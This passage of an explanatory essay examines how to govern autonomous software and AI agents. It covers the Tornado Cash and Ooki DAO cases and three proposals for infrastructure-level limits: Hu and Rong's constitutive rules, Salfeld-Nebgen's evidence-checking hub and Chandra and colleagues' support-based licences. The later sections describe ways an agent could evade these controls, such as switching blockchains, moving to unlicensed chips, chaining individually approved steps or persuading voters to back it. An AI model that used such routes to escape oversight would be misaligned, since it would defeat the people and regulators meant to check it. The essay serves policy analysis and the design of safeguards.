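| Who | What they can do about a running system | What they usually cannot do |
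|---|---|---|
| Author, who wrote the code | Warn users or publish a corrected version | Change copies that other people control |
| Deployer, who put it into operation | Pause or replace it, if they kept a key that allows this | Regain control after giving up the key |
| Host, who supplies a machine or website | Switch off the machine or take down the site | Prevent a restart elsewhere |
| Validator, who approves blockchain transactions | Refuse the program's transactions | Block them for long without many other validators |
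| Token holder, who has a vote | Vote for any change that the code allows | Change the parts that no vote can alter |
| User | Stop using the program and paying for it | Stop other people from using it |
| Gate, such as an exchange or bank | Refuse the program's money or its customers | Affect dealings that bypass the gate |

The author is often the easiest person for prosecutors to find, but may be the least able to stop the program. The people who run validators and gates can do more to stop it, though they did not create it and may have no legal duty to act against it.

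### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Tornado Cash hides the source of payments on Ethereum by mixing them together. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a smart contract that pools deposits of that size, and receives a secret password. Whoever has the password can later withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. An observer can easily link the withdrawal to the deposit if there is only one depositor, but not if there are thousands.

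The developers could originally update the pools, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. They then set up a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members vote on decisions through smart contracts. Its members could change some optional features but not the pools.

Some people used Tornado Cash's pools lawfully, including a donor to Ukraine who feared Russian hackers. A North Korean hacking group used them to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued.

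The Treasury had relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the pools were not property. Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning it requires some control, including the ability to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the sanctions had not prevented the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

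The Treasury also argued that the pools were contracts or services, both of which its regulations list as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with code. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Willett considered the pools a tool for providing a service, not a service in themselves.

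The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. Willett noted that developers can disconnect contracts they still control, so the Treasury may have more power over those. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the Treasury could sanction, and Willett suggested that Congress might update the law. The Treasury went further than the ruling required and removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list altogether in March 2025.

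This reasoning gives developers an incentive to destroy the keys that let them stop a program. The government can treat the power to stop a program as property, so destroying that power may put the program beyond sanctions.

Prosecutors can still charge the developers of software that has no operator. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another of its developers, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could seek a new trial on both.

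Prosecutors have had a clearer success against Bitcoin Fog, another mixing service. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. But Bitcoin Fog had an operator because it took custody of its customers' coins. Storm's case is a harder test of how far a developer is responsible for code that runs without an operator.

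Neither Pertsev's sentence nor Storm's conviction stopped the Tornado Cash pools, Hu and Rong's main example of an incapacitation gap. The sanctions had more effect while they lasted. Hu and Rong cite research which found that the amount of money passing through the pools fell sharply because intermediaries complied. A mixer also becomes less useful as people leave, because it hides each user among the others.

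### Ooki DAO and a defendant that never appeared

The company bZeroX ran a trading service on Ethereum from 2019. Customers used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices, an activity the CFTC regulates in the United States. The company held administrator keys, which let it update the code, pause trading and direct the movement of funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a group of token holders, later called Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, the founders believed this would put the service beyond regulators' reach.

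The CFTC settled with Ooki DAO's founders and also sued the DAO itself. The relevant law applies to any "person", which includes associations. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the agency's argument that anyone who votes tokens to influence a decision has voluntarily joined the group. In the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick agreed that the DAO was an association and could be liable.

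Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently banned the DAO from further violations. The order also required the DAO, and any company that hosted its website or registered its address, to take the site down, as the CFTC (2023) announced. Orrick wrote that this might be the only way to make the ban effective. But removing a website leaves the smart contracts on the blockchain, and somebody else can connect a new site to them.

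The token holders, unlike those of Tornado Cash, had keys that could change the service, so a court could order the group to do something within its power. Enforcing the order is harder if the members are anonymous and refuse to vote to comply.

Nobody appeared for Ooki DAO, so Judge Orrick took the CFTC's well-supported allegations as true. Four outside groups disputed whether token holders controlled the service, but Orrick found that the keys gave the holders control. A defendant that contested the facts might fare better. The judgment did not settle which members would have to pay.

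Under the CFTC's reasoning, someone who votes to pause a harmful program joins the group, as does someone who votes to keep it running. Token holders who fear liability may therefore not vote, even when voting is the only way to use the keys. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting votes to pause or shut down a program.

### Building limits into the infrastructure

Hu and Rong argue that most regulation works by telling someone what to do. This is true of licences and safety assessments as well as punishments, because someone has to apply for the licence or carry out the assessment. Regulators must be able to identify that person, detect violations, exercise legal authority over the person, and change the system by changing what the person does. An agent with an anonymous deployer, sealed hardware, machines in several countries and no override can leave regulators unable to do any of these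 things.

Hu and Rong propose instead building limits into the infrastructure that agents use, just as a barrier in the middle of a road works whether or not the driver knows the law. They draw on the philosopher John Searle's distinction between regulative rules, which govern an existing activity as a speed limit governs driving, and constitutive rules, which define what counts as a move, as the rules of chess do. Under a regulative rule, the owner of a purchasing agent might pay a fine if the agent commits more than 50 units. Under a constitutive rule, the payment system would treat any order past that limit as invalid, and no money would move.

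ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard for registering agents, requires an agent to have an identity before it can build a reputation. ERC-8183, another draft Ethereum standard, holds a customer's payment in a smart contract until an evaluator confirms that the agent has done the work. It can also block funding for a job if the agent's reputation is too low. Hu and Rong acknowledge that both standards govern only the agents that use them.

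The law would still have a role, because people have to build and maintain the infrastructure. A government may be unable to find an agent's deployer, but it can find chip makers, standards bodies and many of the developers who maintain a blockchain's software.

### Checking evidence before an irreversible act

A payment system can check an amount, but other rules depend on facts recorded elsewhere, such as whether a doctor's licence is valid. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, observes that institutions rarely monitor a doctor's reasoning. They require independent evidence before a consequential act, such as prescribing a controlled drug. In a system that applies this principle to AI, an agent can plan as it likes but has no credentials for actions that its organisation has classed as high-risk. To carry one out, it must go through four steps:

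1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A service called the hub issues a random identifier for that request and lists the evidence required.
2. The agent contacts independent sources. Each source checks one fact and signs a statement with the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the statements. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, the identifiers match, no statement has expired and none is missing. It then applies a fixed rule and refuses the action unless the rule permits it.
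4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow permit for it. The hub records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

In one example, a rule lets an agent release new software only if the software has passed its tests, the tests cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved it, and a security scan has found no serious flaws. The agent cannot forge the evidence for these conditions without the sources' signing keys, and it cannot reuse evidence from an earlier release because the identifier would not match.

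The same method could help with the two chemicals that the purchasing agents must never hold together. Before approving an order for either chemical, the hub could require a signed statement that no agent holds the other. But if two agents request different chemicals at the same moment, both statements may be true and both orders may go through. Short expiry times reduce this risk. To eliminate it, the hub would have to handle such orders one at a time and count those it had already approved.

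The hub can verify who signed a statement but not whether the statement is true, so it could accept false statements from a compromised source. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each pass the checks.

### Permission to run that depends on public support

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, address whether an agent should be running at all. They would let the people it affects decide this for one limited period at a time. Verified individuals contribute a special currency for or against the agent, which has none of its own to contribute. If the people on one side contribute *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, that side's strength is

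(√*x*₁ + √*x*₂ + … + √*x*ₙ)².

This formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one, as Chandra and colleagues' example shows.

| Side | Contributions | Total contributed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | Five people give 4 each | 20 | (5 × 2)² = 100 |
| Against | One person gives 36 | 36 | 6² = 36 |

The supporters win even though their opponent contributed more. But if three more people gave 4 each against the agent, the opposition's strength would rise to (6 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 144, and the agent would lose its permission.

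To start, an agent needs a minimum level of support and a set margin over the opposition. A smaller margin can be enough to continue, which prevents the agent from switching on and off with every small change in opinion. The agent must also stay within limits certified by safety evaluators, whatever the vote. A larger margin earns it more computing power, but only up to a certified ceiling:

computing power = the smaller of the ceiling and the amount earned through support.

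The agent receives this budget as a signed licence, similar to the one in Petrie's chip design. The chip halts when the budget or the period runs out, so it keeps running only if the affected people renew the licence.

Chandra and colleagues intend this scheme for agents with a definable community, reversible effects and verifiable results, such as one that allocates electricity in a town. They exclude weapons, personal assistants and general-purpose chatbots. A chip can attest which model ran and how much computing power it used, but people must decide whether it did harm. If they find that it did, the company that deployed the agent forfeits a deposit to the victims. But only victims who had contributed against the agent can receive this money, so those who did not foresee the danger would get nothing.

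The formula also gives more weight to anyone who can pose as several people. If the opponent in the example posed as nine people giving 4 each, the opposition's strength would be (9 × 2)² = 324 instead of 36. Chandra and colleagues assume that another system verifies identities. They leave open the harder problem of an agent that persuades real people to support it. Spore.fun's agents already need to attract buyers for their tokens, so an agent could plausibly have a reason to win over the people who vote on it.

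### Agents that avoid the checkpoint

An agent can escape one blockchain's limits by moving to another. Hu and Rong cite as a precedent the Bitcoin miners who moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021. They think this problem is easier to manage than finding anonymous deployers, because there are fewer infrastructure builders for governments to coordinate. But one permissive blockchain may be enough for an agent that can do all its business there.

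Chandra and colleagues' licences have a similar weakness, since an agent with its own copy of a model could move to chips that do not check for a licence. Under their scheme, a company whose agent kept within its authorised limits would owe no more than its deposit if the agent did harm. This cap on liability might persuade a company to stay in the scheme, but it gives an agent with no company behind it no reason to stay.

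Checks are harder to avoid when they protect the agent's target rather than something it uses along the way. An agent can rent a different computer, but if it is trying to release software on one company's servers and only the hub has the credentials, it must pass the hub's checks or break in. Salfeld-Nebgen's design is therefore the strongest of the three against evasion, provided that the action has only one possible target. If many pharmacies sell a drug, an agent can avoid their checks by buying from one that requires no evidence.

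Governments deal with careless pharmacies by licensing them. They could regulate other businesses that control access to goods in a similar way, for example by requiring chemical suppliers to demand a permit for every order, whether from a person or a software agent. This places the duty on businesses that have operators, so it works even when the agent has none.

### Engineers as lawmakers

All three proposals give power to whoever sets the limits. Hu and Rong raise this objection to their own proposal, warning that chip makers and blockchain developers often answer less to the public than the regulators they would displace. They set four conditions that such limits must meet:

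- **Legitimacy:** the people who set the limits need recognised authority to do so. Building codes get theirs from democratic institutions. Votes by token holders are a poor substitute, because they favour the wealthy, attract few voters and exclude people who hold no tokens.
- **Contestability:** people must be able to challenge and revise the limits, for example through an upgrade process or an expiry date.
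- **Transparency:** the designers must explain the values and trade-offs behind the limits in ordinary language, as well as publishing the code.
- **Non-domination:** no designer, wealthy token holder or machine operator may use the infrastructure to exercise arbitrary power over others.

Blockchains are attractive for enforcing limits because nobody can easily switch the limits off, and the second condition conflicts with this. If developers gave up control of a faulty limit, as Tornado Cash's developers did with the pools, nobody could correct it.

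Salfeld-Nebgen's design largely avoids the objection when it enforces rules that a legislature has already made, such as who may prescribe a drug. The rule is also short enough for a court to examine. But somebody must decide which actions are high-risk, which sources to trust and whether 80% test coverage is enough. Salfeld-Nebgen lets the organisation that uses the system classify the actions and set the rules, and that organisation may also be the one that wants the agent to act.

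Chandra and colleagues give affected people a direct say, but others decide who counts as affected. The company that deploys the agent sets the minimum support and the margins before voting begins, and could choose ones that are easy to meet. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences could ignore the result. Chandra and colleagues suggest giving the key to a regulator or an independent agent, or dividing it among representatives of the people affected.

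Engineers can build a check without having the final say over what it enforces. For example, the SEC uses powers granted by Congress to require US brokers' software to block oversized orders. The public can comment on SEC rules before they are adopted, and courts can overturn them. Lawmakers could use the same arrangement for chip makers, cloud companies and stablecoin issuers. This arrangement is much harder to apply to a blockchain whose developers and validators live in dozens of countries, because no single legislature represents everyone the limits would affect.
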